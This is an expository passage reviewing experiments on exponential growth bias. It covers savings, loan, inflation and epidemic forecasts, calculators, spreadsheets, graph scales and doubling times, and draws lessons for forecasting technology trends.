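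The students who knew the formula also made better guesses without a calculator, about loans as well as savings. Foltice and Langer conclude that learning the formula gives people some intuitive grasp of exponential growth. That is plausible, but people who are good with numbers are more likely both to remember a formula and to guess well. People who know the formula also know what to approximate. If the answer is 1.1^32, for example, they can get close by squaring 1.1 five times on paper.

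Loans are harder than savings because a borrower pays interest and repays the debt at the same time. In a loan with equal instalments, the early payments are mostly interest, so the debt shrinks slowly at first. If the borrower takes out an amount A at an interest rate i per period and repays it in N instalments, the debt remaining after n of them is

A × [1 − ((1 + i)^n − 1) / ((1 + i)^N − 1)]

A borrower who takes out a $200,000 loan at 10% a year, repaid monthly over thirty years, still owes about $163,300 after fifteen years. People who assume the balance falls in a straight line say $100,000, since half of the time has passed. Using the savings formula gives 200,000 × 1.1^15, or $835,450, more than four times the original loan, because the formula ignores the repayments.

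Students did give answers of this kind. Foltice and Langer (2016), in a working paper also called *In Equations We Trust?*, attributed them to participants who knew the savings formula and applied a variation of it to debt. The published version qualifies this explanation, reporting answers above the original loan both from people who knew the formula and from people who did not. It also warns against relying too much on a calculator. So a misapplied formula explains some of the absurd answers, but it isn't clear how the other participants arrived at theirs.

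In the 2015 experiment, Foltice asked 251 Münster students eight loan questions in each of three rounds. They could use a scientific calculator throughout and earned more if they were accurate. None of them knew the correct formula at the outset. Foltice excluded 109 students because too few of their answers in at least one round were possible. Many of those excluded could compound correctly but had used some form of the savings formula.

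The 142 students who remained made the opposite mistake. To measure it, Foltice used a scale that Foltice and Langer had developed, called θ (theta). It runs in the other direction from Levy and Tasoff's α, so that 0 is a correct answer and 1 is straight-line growth. A value above 1 means that the person expects even less than straight-line growth, and a negative value means that they expect too much. For a quantity growing at rate i over t periods, the person perceives growth by a factor of

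1 + (t × i)^θ × ((1 + i)^t − 1)^(1−θ)

The first bracket is the gain under straight-line growth and the second is the true gain. θ sets how much weight each gets. For $30,000 growing at 10% for thirty years, the straight-line gain is $90,000 and the true gain is about $493,000. A θ of 0.5 gives a gain of about $211,000.

The median θ of the remaining students was 0.90 before any teaching. A student with that θ would believe that about $109,500 was still owed halfway through the $200,000 loan. The median probably exaggerates the bias of the whole group, because Foltice had removed the answers that were much too high and kept those that were much too low. Still, hardly anyone had found the right method, and they could not get it from the calculator.

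A borrower who has made every payment cannot owe more than the original loan, so an answer of $835,450 is obviously wrong. Technology forecasts seldom have such a ceiling. A projected thousandfold increase may come from a wrong formula or from ten ordinary doublings, and the forecaster cannot tell which from its size alone.

### Outside the business school

In the 2025 survey of 354 American adults, Foltice asked about inflation as well as the $30,000 savings account. Participants read that an average car costs $30,000 today and estimated what it would cost after years of inflation at a given rate. The calculation is the same in both cases, and so are the correct answers. These are the results for the thirty-year questions, which participants answered first without and then with a calculator:

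| Question | Correct answer | Median, no calculator | Median, calculator | Correct with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at 5% | $129,658 | $81,500 | $124,242 | 36% |
| Savings at 10% | $523,482 | $125,000 | $300,000 | 39% |
| Inflation at 5% | $129,658 | $75,000 | $88,214 | 29% |
| Inflation at 10% | $523,482 | $120,000 | $150,000 | 31% |

The calculator helped, but much less than it had helped the German students. All four questions would have been level 1 in their experiment, where 89% of answers were right with a calculator, compared with about a third here. The two studies define a right answer differently. Foltice allowed for rounding to the nearest thousand dollars, while Cordes and colleagues accepted anything within 10%. But the medians don't depend on the definition, and the median answer for savings at 10% was still more than $220,000 too low with a calculator.

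The averages combine two very different groups. Of the 354 participants, 166 got at least one of the four calculator questions right, and 188 got none. Among the 188, the median θ with a calculator was exactly 1 for both savings and inflation. At 10% over thirty years, that means an answer of $120,000. For these people, nearly all of the error was conceptual. The 166 had a median θ of 0 with the calculator, which is partly true by definition, because Foltice sorted people by whether they had calculated correctly. Their guesses without a calculator are more informative. On savings questions, the median θ of those guesses was 0.30, compared with 1.00 for the others, which matches what Foltice and Langer had found among students.

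Motivation might explain some of the gap between the Americans and the Germans, since Foltice paid every participant $8 regardless of accuracy and some may not have bothered with the calculator. But most participants had evidently been willing to calculate and had not known how. After the tutorial, the same people on the same flat pay answered 64% of the calculator questions correctly, up from about a third, and the median θ of the 188 fell from 1 to 0.

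The difference between the savings and inflation questions is the result that matters most for technology. Participants with a calculator answered 37.5% of the savings questions correctly but 29.5% of the inflation questions, although the numbers to enter were identical. One likely reason is that the savings question states that interest "is compounded annually and reinvested into the account", while the inflation question gives only an average annual rate, so readers must realise for themselves that each year's increase builds on the last. Reports about technology usually resemble the inflation question, stating that something improves by 40% a year without adding that the improvement compounds.

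Some participants may also have understood the inflation question but rejected the correct answer because $523,000 sounds ridiculous for a family car. A calculator would not prevent this, and the survey results don't show which participants rejected the answer and which failed to see that prices compound.

The tutorial results are also limited because Foltice had no group that repeated the questions without the tutorial, and because the practice problems were nearly copies of the test questions, down to the $30,000 account and the $30,000 car. Participants' unaided guesses improved too, but they had just worked through the $352,000 example and could have adjusted from that figure without understanding growth any better. Even under these favourable conditions, more than a third of the calculator answers were wrong.

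Foltice did not test how long the lesson's effect lasted, but the 2015 loan experiment included such a test. Some students learned a rule of thumb for the share of a loan still owed, which adds the interest rate to the share of the time remaining. Others learned a more accurate version that first multiplies the interest rate by a tenth of the loan's length in years. For the $200,000 loan, the simple rule gives a remaining debt of $120,000 and the more accurate one $160,000, against a true figure of about $163,300. Foltice found that students applied their rule correctly to an average of 7.3 of the eight questions directly after the lesson, and to 3.6 three weeks later with the same calculators on their desks.

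## A spreadsheet that did not help

In a laboratory experiment by Levy and Tasoff, a spreadsheet made almost no difference. They recruited 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California in late 2011 and randomly assigned most of them to work either without aids or with a spreadsheet. The result is surprising because most of the German business students answered simple questions about compound growth exactly with a pocket calculator, and a spreadsheet can do everything a calculator can, as well as repeat a step thirty times in a few seconds.

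### Thirty-two questions about pairs of assets

Every question described two assets, A and B, and asked what number X would make them worth the same after a given number of periods. There were four kinds of question, with eight of each. The table gives an example of each kind, along with the answer someone would give if they ignored compounding and what that answer would earn.

| Kind | Example | Correct X | X without compounding | Payment for that answer |
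|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deposit | A starts at $90 and grows 25% per period for 10 periods. B stays at $X. | $838.19 | $315 | $0 |
| Regular saving | A receives $10 at the start of each of 30 periods and earns 5% per period. B pays $X at the end. | $697.61 | $532.50 | $19.40 |
| Two growth rates | A starts at $100 and grows 5% per period for 25 periods. B starts at $X and grows 8%. | $49.45 | $75 | $0 |
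| Fluctuating rate | A starts at $100 and grows 40% in odd periods and 0% in even ones, for 10 periods. B starts at $100 and grows X% in every period. | 18.3% | 20% | $24.16 |

A spreadsheet solves the first example with one formula, =90*1.25^10. A student who has forgotten about powers can type 90 in one cell and fill the ten cells below it with a formula that multiplies the cell above by 1.25. The savings example works the same way, except that each row first adds $10 to the balance above. The calculator had barely helped the German students with questions of this kind, but a spreadsheet has an advantage here because nobody has to key in thirty steps by hand.

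The computer picked one question at random for payment. An exact answer earned $25, and the penalty grew with the square of the percentage error. An answer that was 10% off earned $24, and one that was 50% off earned nothing.

Students went through the questions twice. The first time, everyone worked without aids, gave rough answers that earned nothing, and stated what they would pay for help. The second time, the answers counted and one group had the spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff analysed 48 students without an aid and 36 with the spreadsheet, after dropping six for whom they could not estimate α (the measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 means assuming straight-line growth).

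### How large a benefit they could have missed

| Average | No aid | Spreadsheet | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the first answers would have earned | $7.89 | $6.86 | −$1.03 | $0.55 |
| What the final answers would have earned | $11.33 | $11.47 | $0.14 | $1.10 |
| Improvement | $3.44 | $4.61 | $1.17 | $0.94 |
| α | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The differences in final earnings and in α are not statistically significant, but a small experiment can miss a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the spreadsheet's effect on final earnings, about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, runs from a reduction of about $2 to an increase of about $2.30. Comparing improvements instead, to allow for the spreadsheet group's worse start, raises the upper limit to about $3.

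A perfect tool would have been worth $13.67, the gap between $11.33 and the maximum of $25. Levy and Tasoff could therefore have failed to detect a benefit from the spreadsheet if it closed a sixth of that gap, or perhaps a fifth, but they would have been unlikely to miss a benefit that closed half of it.

The result for α is much less conclusive, because the experiment was too small to distinguish a useless spreadsheet from a very useful one. The upper limit is a gain of 0.31, which would bring the average to 0.96. Even that would not mean that nearly everyone was right, because some students overestimated growth and had an α above 1, which raises the average.

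Earnings can also fail to reflect improvement. A student whose error shrinks from 90% to 55% still earns nothing, and one who goes from 10% off to exact gains only $1. Bias barely lowers earnings on the fluctuating-rate questions. Someone who ignored compounding completely would earn an average of about $22 on those eight questions, compared with about $7 on the eight single-deposit questions. Even a perfect spreadsheet could add only about $3 to that person's earnings on the fluctuating-rate questions, which make up a quarter of the test.

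### What students would pay for help

For each question, students named the most they would pay for the spreadsheet and for the correct answer. The correct answer was worth an average of $13.67 to a student without aids, but those students offered only $5.70 for it. Their offers imply that they expected to earn at least $19.30 on their own, but they earned $11.33. Levy and Tasoff found that 86% of them were overconfident in this sense.

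Misunderstanding the rules is an unlikely explanation, because every student had to work out that someone who expected to earn $9.50 unaided should offer $15.50 before they could get past the instructions. It is also not enough to say that students knew their guesses were rough but didn't know they were biased. Levy and Tasoff simulated students whose answers were just as scattered but not systematically wrong, and found that even these simulated students should have offered about $11.

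Students offered an average of about $4.50 for the spreadsheet, more than even the most favourable estimate of its value. In 44% of cases, they offered exactly as much for it as for the correct answer. But they had not seen the spreadsheet when they made these offers, so some may have expected something more familiar.

Levy and Tasoff conclude that the people who most need help have the least demand for it. Their main evidence is that students with a lower α were more overconfident, but this follows partly from how they measure overconfidence. They subtract both earnings and the offer from $25, so a student who earns little counts as more overconfident unless their offer is high enough to compensate. The results for students who had taken at least two advanced maths courses are better evidence. These students were less overconfident, about half because they earned more and half because they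 offered more for the answer, even though they needed it less.

Forecasters may not correct their own bias even though the calculation is easy. A person who is confident in a guess has little reason to check it, and nothing about the guess itself shows that it is too low.

### Being allowed to calculate

Levy and Tasoff let participants in their national survey use any tool and ask anyone for help. A third of the participants (184 of 561) still had an α of zero, meaning that they ignored compounding entirely, and only 4% were almost perfectly accurate. Among the Claremont students, who had no aids, a smaller share (16%) ignored compounding entirely.

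Answers to individual questions suggest what happened. One question asked what $100 becomes after fifty periods of 5% growth. The correct answer is $1,146.74, but the median answer was $350, which is what straight-line growth gives. The 75th-percentile answer was correct to the cent. Nobody would guess that figure, so some participants must have used a tool. But many of those who answered $350 had probably calculated too, by multiplying $5 by fifty and adding the original $100.

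Allowing people to calculate therefore does not guarantee accurate answers. Participants in this survey earned only 80 cents for a correct answer, so some may not have thought calculating was worth the trouble. Levy and Tasoff also asked participants whether they knew which maths the questions required, and those who said yes were no more accurate than the others.

Participants who used an online financial calculator had an α about 0.35 higher than similar participants who did not. Those who used a simple calculator did no better than others, and those who used a spreadsheet scored only about 0.1 higher, which could be due to chance. An online financial calculator typically asks for an amount, a rate and a number of years and then does the compounding, but people using a simple calculator or a blank spreadsheet have to work out the method themselves. Participants chose their own tools, so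 the comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the difference.

After the first ten questions, Levy and Tasoff also gave 185 of the 569 participants help they had not asked for, an interactive graph beneath each new question. It showed $100 growing at the relevant rate over any period they chose, so they could almost read off the answers to the simplest questions. The graph had no detectable effect. Levy and Tasoff suggest that those who could have benefited were already using tools, but their own figures make this doubtful. Of the 58 participants who had ignored compounding on the first ten questions and then saw the graph, 34 (59%) continued to ignore compounding, compared with 78 of 126 (62%) without the graph. These people had a great deal to gain and evidently had not found a tool that worked for them.

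Even in the laboratory, some students may not have used the spreadsheet. They had to click a button to open it, and Levy and Tasoff do not report how many did.

### Why the calculator helped and the spreadsheet did not

Sample size alone cannot explain the difference between the Claremont and German results. The pocket calculator was worth an average of €7.04 out of a possible €15 to the German students, or 47% of the maximum. The spreadsheet could plausibly have been worth at most $3 out of $25, or 12%. The different payment rules make this contrast more striking, because a student who went from the typical German error of 74% to an exact answer would have gained the full $25 under Levy and Tasoff's rule.

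The experiments' designs explain a little of the gap. The Claremont students without aids improved by $3.44 between their first and final answers, probably because only the final answers could earn money. If Levy and Tasoff had tested only the spreadsheet group, they would have attributed its entire $4.61 gain to the spreadsheet, even though students without it gained three-quarters as much. Cordes and colleagues may have overstated the calculator's benefit in the same way, though probably by less, because their students' first answers could also earn money.

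The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Twelve of the 14 German questions were of the kinds where the calculator worked well. Suppose the spreadsheet had helped the Claremont students as much as the calculator helped the Germans on single-deposit questions, and not at all on the other 24. Average earnings would have risen by about $3.40, only slightly more than the upper limit. But this assumes that the spreadsheet was useless for the questions with two growth rates, and the Germans handled similar questions well with a calculator. Results for each kind of question would help settle this, but Levy and Tasoff report only the spreadsheet's overall effect.

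In the fluctuating-rate questions, the hard part is finding the right rate, and a spreadsheet can make it easier to get that rate wrong. The national survey included an asset that alternately lost 20% and gained 25%. It ends up where it started, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but 58% of participants thought it would grow. They seem to have averaged the two rates. A forecaster can do the same with a technology that alternately doubles one year and stalls the next. The average of 100% and 0% is 50%, but the technology grows by 41% a year. Neglecting compounding makes the forecast too high here. After twenty years the technology will have improved 1,024-fold, while a spreadsheet that compounds the average will show 3,325-fold.

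The Claremont students may also have lacked patience. They had no time limit, but most finished within an hour, in which they answered 32 questions twice and made 64 offers. That left them less than a minute per question on each pass, compared with about 1.4 minutes per question for the Germans, who had calculators. A student out of practice with spreadsheets needs more than a minute to set up thirty rows of savings.

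Unfamiliar software could have discouraged the students further. Levy and Tasoff built their own spreadsheet into the experiment and gave students no practice with it beforehand, because practice might have hinted at the method. The spreadsheet resembled Microsoft Excel and could do every calculation required, so Levy and Tasoff doubt it was an obstacle but cannot rule it out. The German experimenters explained the calculator in advance and helped anyone who asked.

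The two groups also differed in training. All of the Germans had recently studied compound interest at length, whereas Levy and Tasoff did not select students for financial knowledge. Foltice's survey of American adults fits an explanation based on training, since the calculator made some people's answers exact while the rest still answered as if growth were linear. But training and difficulty are hard to separate, because a question is difficult mainly for people who have not learned how to solve it.

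### Lessons and planning tools

After Foltice's tutorial, participants who had a ready-made spreadsheet answered 68% of the questions correctly, while those who had learned the formula and used a calculator answered 60.5% correctly. So people can use a spreadsheet well when someone has already entered the formula and shown them where to type the rate and the number of years. This supports the view that the Claremont students struggled because they didn't know what to put in the cells.

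General education seems to help less than a lesson immediately before the task. In *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, Foltice and Langer (2015) tested undergraduates at a leading American university. Significantly more of the older students than of the first-years said they had learned about compound interest, but the two groups' results did not differ significantly. Having come across the subject once evidently prepares students less well than the German students' courses did.

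Levy, Tasoff and other economists later gave workers an online retirement calculator that does the compounding for its users (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2023, *Are retirement planning tools substitutes or complements to financial capability?*). Every participant saw a projection of the income they would need in retirement. A randomly chosen group also saw how much income their savings would provide and the size of the shortfall, and could try out different contributions. This group's contributions rose by an average of $174 a year, or 2.3%.

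The effect was larger among workers with more financial knowledge, so the tool complemented people's skills. If calculation were the only obstacle, people who cannot compound should have gained the most from a tool that does it for them. Perhaps knowledgeable workers were better at deciding what to do about the shortfall, or found the projection more believable. However, Goda and colleagues measured savings, not the accuracy of predictions, and a worker could understand the projection perfectly but have no money to spare.

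Personal teaching may achieve more. Levy and Tasoff cite Changcheng Song's field experiment in rural China, in which face-to-face explanation of compounding, together with financial advice, had a large effect on savings. Because the two were combined, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from understanding compound growth and how much from the advice to save more.

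## Working from past observations and from doubling times

Questions about savings accounts give participants the growth rate, but a technology forecaster usually has to estimate it from past figures. The earliest experiments on exponential growth bias tested this estimation together with compounding. They suggest that people make most of their error when estimating the rate, before they start compounding.

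### Five numbers from the past

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of past figures intuitively. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarise the results and give an example. An index stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. The task is to predict its value in 1980. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction is 22,026.

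Most people's answers to such questions were far too low. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants in the 1975 experiment gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found a formula that described the answers well. Suppose the true series multiplies by e^b every year, where e is about 2.718 (in the example, b is 1). People extend it as if it multiplied each year by

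m × e^(βb)

Here β (beta) is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and m is a general willingness to name large numbers. The original papers use α for m, but this α is unrelated to Levy and Tasoff's. For a perfect forecaster, β and m would both be 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while m was 1 or slightly more.

In the example, someone with a β of 0.20 perceives growth of about 22% a year instead of 172%. Their forecast for 1980 is about 400, or 650 if m is 1.1. Extending the series in a straight line, by adding the latest yearly increase of 93 five more times, gives 613, which is close to the second figure. But when the experimenters asked for a forecast for every year in turn, the answers rose by the same factor each time rather than by the same amount. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential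 time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), conclude that people use the correct rule with the wrong growth rate.

If the bias means neglecting compounding, these people hardly had it. They compounded, but they misread the growth rate in the series. Using a calculator only to compound would not have helped them, because 148 × 1.22^5 is still about 400. They needed to use it first to find the yearly growth factor, which is 148 / 55, or about 2.69. Compounding that for five years gives about 20,900, only 5% too low.

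### Other explanations for the low answers

The students in these experiments had little chance to do that division. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to apply formal mathematical rules and gave them 30 seconds per problem. Students in the 1978 experiment had 20 seconds. The results therefore describe people's quick judgments of a column of figures, which a forecaster with a spreadsheet does not need to rely on.

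Five numbers are also not enough to show that growth is exponential. In 1977, G. V. Jones suggested that people might be fitting a polynomial, which is a curve built from powers of time such as squares and cubes. The simplest polynomial that passes through all five points reaches 4,353 in 1980, a fifth of the exponential value. Someone who gave that answer would be among the 90% who gave less than half of the exponential value, even though their curve fits the past perfectly. But two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of the exponential value, so Jones's suggestion can justify only the milder errors.

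Wagenaar and Timmers tested Jones's idea on 128 psychology students in Leiden by changing how many figures they saw. Some students saw only 3, 20 and 148. Others saw the five original figures, or seven figures covering the same range. A polynomial through more points rises faster, so on Jones's account students who saw more figures should have given higher forecasts. The opposite happened. The table gives the typical answers implied by the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' forecasts:

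| Figures shown | Typical answer | Simplest polynomial | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 780 | 737 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | about 440 | 2,625 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | about 320 | 4,035 | about 8,100 |

The correct answer is lower than 22,026 because Wagenaar and Timmers counted four steps beyond the last figure, not five. Some students may have counted five, since the question asked for the value after "another" five years. The answers were even further off by that count.

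The students could have been fitting a polynomial when they were given three figures, but clearly not when they were given five or seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when the figures are closer together. If so, forecasters should be wary of judging growth by eye from frequent data. A quantity that quadruples every year rises by only about 12% a month, so a column of monthly figures may look almost flat at the start. Extra figures do no harm to someone who calculates the growth rate, and they usually make the estimate more reliable.

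People may also be reluctant to write down very large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar explored this by giving students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the best prediction for five years later is 3. The median student's β rose from about 0.2 to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were essentially right. Another group estimated when a falling series would reach a certain level. The correct year was always 1980, and typically three-quarters of this group answered 1982 or earlier.

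Many measures can be inverted in this way. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest quoting how much petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol, and a forecaster could track the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations per dollar. A falling series is easier to forecast because the answer lies between the last figure and zero, whereas a rising series has no upper limit. Even so, the typical student accounted for only about 60% of the exponent.

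The main 1975 result still holds despite these objections, but only for people forecasting from rising numbers without aids. Their forecasts were too low even compared with a polynomial. But much of the error depended on how the experimenters presented the series, and little seems to come from not knowing that growth compounds.

### Forecasting real case counts

In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with real quantities that mattered to participants. On 28 March 2020, they recruited 1,198 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read a mock news article with five weekly totals of COVID-19 cases and deaths, the last from the day before. One group saw the totals in a table, another in line graphs and a third in the text. Everyone predicted the totals three, six and nine days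 after the article's date and rated their confidence.

People who saw the table made more accurate forecasts than those who saw the graph, and Fansher and colleagues found the same in their later experiments. Yet the people who saw the graph were more confident. Similarly, giving the German students a calculator for the hardest savings questions raised their confidence much more than their accuracy.

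The advantage of tables agrees with the 1975 results, in which people took into account a larger share of the growth when they saw numbers. A likely reason is that a table keeps the early values readable. The United States had 75 confirmed cases on 1 March and roughly 100,000 by the time of the experiment. On an ordinary graph that reaches 100,000, a point at 75 looks the same as zero, so readers can't see by what factor the total has grown since. With a table, they can divide one week's figure by the previous week's.

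Tables are better than graphs for only some kinds of forecast. Fansher and colleagues cite a 1984 review in which tables did better in 12 studies and graphs in seven, while ten found no difference. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which graphs were better for data with a trend. Exponential growth may be an exception to this because so much of its history lies close together at the bottom of the graph.

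A third of the participants (400 people) predicted a total lower than the current one, which is impossible for a running count. Perhaps they thought the question was about new cases, in which case a calculator wouldn't have helped them. Fansher and colleagues reasonably excluded them, but most of the excluded forecasts were below 1,000, so the remaining sample looks better at forecasting than the full group was.

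### Linear and logarithmic graphs

An ordinary graph has a linear scale, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 is as high as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and a reader can extend it with a ruler because the person who drew the graph has already done the hard part of the calculation.

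In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants looked at graphs of the first twenty days of an epidemic and predicted the number of cases on day 30. Their predictions were close to the true value when the graph had a logarithmic scale and far too low when it had a linear one. The underestimates were worse when the epidemic was more advanced.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered around the curve. They did better when the points lay exactly on the curve or the scale was logarithmic, and mathematical knowledge also helped.

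Noise is a problem for intuitive forecasts of technology, because real measurements rarely lie exactly on a curve. It affects forecasters less when they fit a line to the data in a spreadsheet, as they can for the computing power used to train AI models.

However, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found a drawback to logarithmic graphs when they tested people on describing graphs as well as on making predictions. According to a summary by Da Silva, Gupta and Monzani (2023) in *Highlights in psychology*, the linear scale misled people about the future course of the growth, but the logarithmic scale caused more mistakes when people described the graph. A reader used to linear scales would read a point halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000 as 550, when it stands for about 316. The same reader may also take a straight line to mean that a constant amount is added every day.

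This may help explain why, as *The exponential growth bias in graphs* puts it, earlier research on the bias in graphs "yielded conflicting results". Researchers who ask for predictions will tend to favour logarithmic scales, and those who ask people to read off values will tend to favour linear ones.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also gave their participants a short mathematics lesson, which reduced their difficulties with both scales. People with more mathematical education did no better than the others before the lesson, but they learned more from it. Similarly, Goda and colleagues found that their retirement calculator had a larger effect on workers who knew more about finance.

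### The same epidemic described in two ways

The way a growth rate is expressed can also make it easier or harder to use. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed, Schonger and Sele asked 459 university students about their imaginary outbreak of 974 cases. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if the country took measures such as social distancing. Others read that cases doubled every three days, or every eight days with the measures. Half of each group predicted numbers of cases, and the other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

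The students had no calculators. In the table, "biased" is the share who underestimated the growth or, in the last row of each kind, the benefit of slowing it:

| Question | Correct answer | Median, daily rate | Biased | Median, doubling time | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
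| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 42% | 30 | 21% |
| Days to 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 54% | 80 | 28% |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 44% | 50 | 36% |

For fast growth, the median forecast was 17 times as high when students read the doubling time as when they read the daily rate. On Levy and Tasoff's scale, the median answers correspond to an α of about 0.3 for the daily rate and 0.74 for the doubling time. A person whose α stayed at 0.65 would estimate about 108,000 cases from the daily rate and 149,000 from the doubling time. So the change in wording evidently did more than give students fewer periods over which to neglect compounding.

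The likely explanation is that the doubling time let students calculate in their heads, since ten doublings are much easier to work out than 1.26^30. Rounding the 974 cases to 1,000 makes each step easy, although students could still lose count. The median answer, 256,000, is 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students may have miscounted or stopped two doublings early, but nobody recorded how they arrived at their answers.

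The slow outbreak is harder to work out by counting doublings because thirty days contain 3.75 doubling times of eight days. Someone who rounds this up to four doublings gets about 16,000 cases, close to the median answer of 15,000 and slightly above the correct figure. Whole doublings are often accurate enough for a forecaster, since an error of a quarter of a doubling changes the result by at most 19%.

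News reports often give doubling times, but a forecaster who has only a growth rate must convert it. Schonger and Sele, in their 2021 reanalysis of the experiment, recommend dividing 72 by the percentage, a variant of the shortcut that uses 70. This works well for 9% a day, but for 26% it gives 2.8 days instead of three. Over thirty days, that error adds most of an extra doubling and raises the forecast from a million cases to about 1.8 million. A forecaster who has past figures can avoid the conversion by looking up when the quantity was half its present size.

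### Asking when instead of how much

Students did best when they had to name a time. The median answer for the fast outbreak was exactly right in both groups. Similarly, Timmers and Wagenaar's students did well at saying when a falling series would reach a given level. Technology forecasters can also ask for a time, for example "When will machines be a thousand times as fast?" instead of "How fast will they be in ten years?"

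Part of the improvement comes from the units, because the same misperception of growth produces a much smaller percentage error when the answer is a time than when it is a number of cases. Someone who perceives growth of 20% a day instead of 26% will expect about 231,000 cases after thirty days, which is 77% too low. The same person will expect the outbreak to take 38 days to reach a million cases, which is 27% too long.

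Units cannot explain everything, though. Someone who underestimates growth should give a biased answer to either question, yet among students who read the daily rate, the share who were biased fell from 90% to 42%. Luck may have helped, since "a month" is a natural guess for someone who has no idea, and it was correct for the fast outbreak. Students who read the daily rate did worse on the slow outbreak, where the right answer was 80 days and slightly more than half of them guessed too long.

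The students showed the bias despite knowing about it. Among those who predicted numbers of cases, 83% of the daily-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but most of them had guessed too low themselves.

### Why slower growth is so hard to judge

The doubling time helped least when students had to estimate how many cases the measures would prevent. Their median answer was 82,000, while the correct answer was about 985,000. Their median projections for the two outbreaks were 256,000 and 15,000 cases, a difference of 241,000. Students seem to have underestimated the benefit of slowing growth even relative to these projections.

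Schonger and Sele checked this by comparing each student's answers. Among students who answered the question about the measures before projecting the two outbreaks, 66% of the daily-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a benefit smaller than the difference between their own two projections.

To answer correctly, a student has to project both outbreaks and subtract one result from the other. The measures cut the daily growth rate from 26% to 9%, which prevents almost 99% of the cases because the difference between the rates compounds for thirty days. But the question puts the two rates side by side, so students may see that the rate fell by about two-thirds and conclude that the measures prevent about two-thirds of the cases. In the doubling-time version, students also had to keep track of ten doublings for one outbreak and nearly four for the other.

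Making the two projections first made students much more consistent, although it couldn't correct errors in the projections themselves. In the 2021 reanalysis, Schonger and Sele estimate that when students in the doubling-time group answered the harder question first, their stated benefit was only 14% of the difference between their two projections, compared with 81% when they made the projections first. In the daily-rate group, the figure rose from 37% to 69%. The estimates exclude students whose stated benefit was higher than their projection for the fast outbreak, which probably makes the percentages too low.

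### When a flatter forecast is reasonable

People who flatten a trend when they extend it (trend dampening) may be right to do so. Fansher and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers, which argues that people reasonably expect exponential growth to slow because much of it turns out to be the early part of logistic growth. A logistic curve starts out almost exponentially and levels off as it approaches a limit, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele similarly say in a footnote that most or all processes people call exponential have some limit, so a logistic model may be better for the long run.

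The early figures often give no warning. Suppose that two quantities start at 1 and initially double every period, but one of them has a limit of 1,000:

| Period | Exponential growth | Logistic growth with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After five periods the two differ by 3%, which measurement error could hide. A forecaster who has only the logistic figures at that point and uses a spreadsheet to continue the doubling would predict about a million for period 20, a thousand times too high. Someone who keeps adding the latest increase of about 15 would predict 260, about a quarter of the true value, so the person who ignores compounding makes the better forecast here. But if the limit were ten million, the quantity would reach about 950,000 in period 20, and the spreadsheet would be nearly right. The forecaster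 cannot tell from the first five periods which limit applies.

Fansher and colleagues begin their article by asking readers to project the number of US COVID-19 cases from 75 on 1 March 2020 and 7,038 on 18 March. Those figures imply a doubling about every 2.6 days, which would give about 46,000 cases on 25 March and 1.9 million on 8 April. The first projection was slightly too low, as the count had already passed 50,000. The second was almost five times the recorded count of about 400,000. Most states had by then ordered residents to stay at home. Someone who intuitively underestimated exponential growth could easily have made a better forecast than this calculation for 8 April, despite making a worse one for 25 March.

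So trend dampening can improve forecasts, but it does not explain most of the results above. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what would happen "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate for the whole period. Even if participants ignored these assumptions out of habit, the students who read "26% a day" and those who read "doubles every 3 days" should have flattened the growth equally, since they were thinking about the same outbreak and the same limits. Their median forecasts were 15,000 and 256,000 respectively, a difference that an expectation that epidemics slow down cannot explain.

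People also show exponential growth bias when they estimate past growth, where caution about the future can't explain the error. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked participants to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

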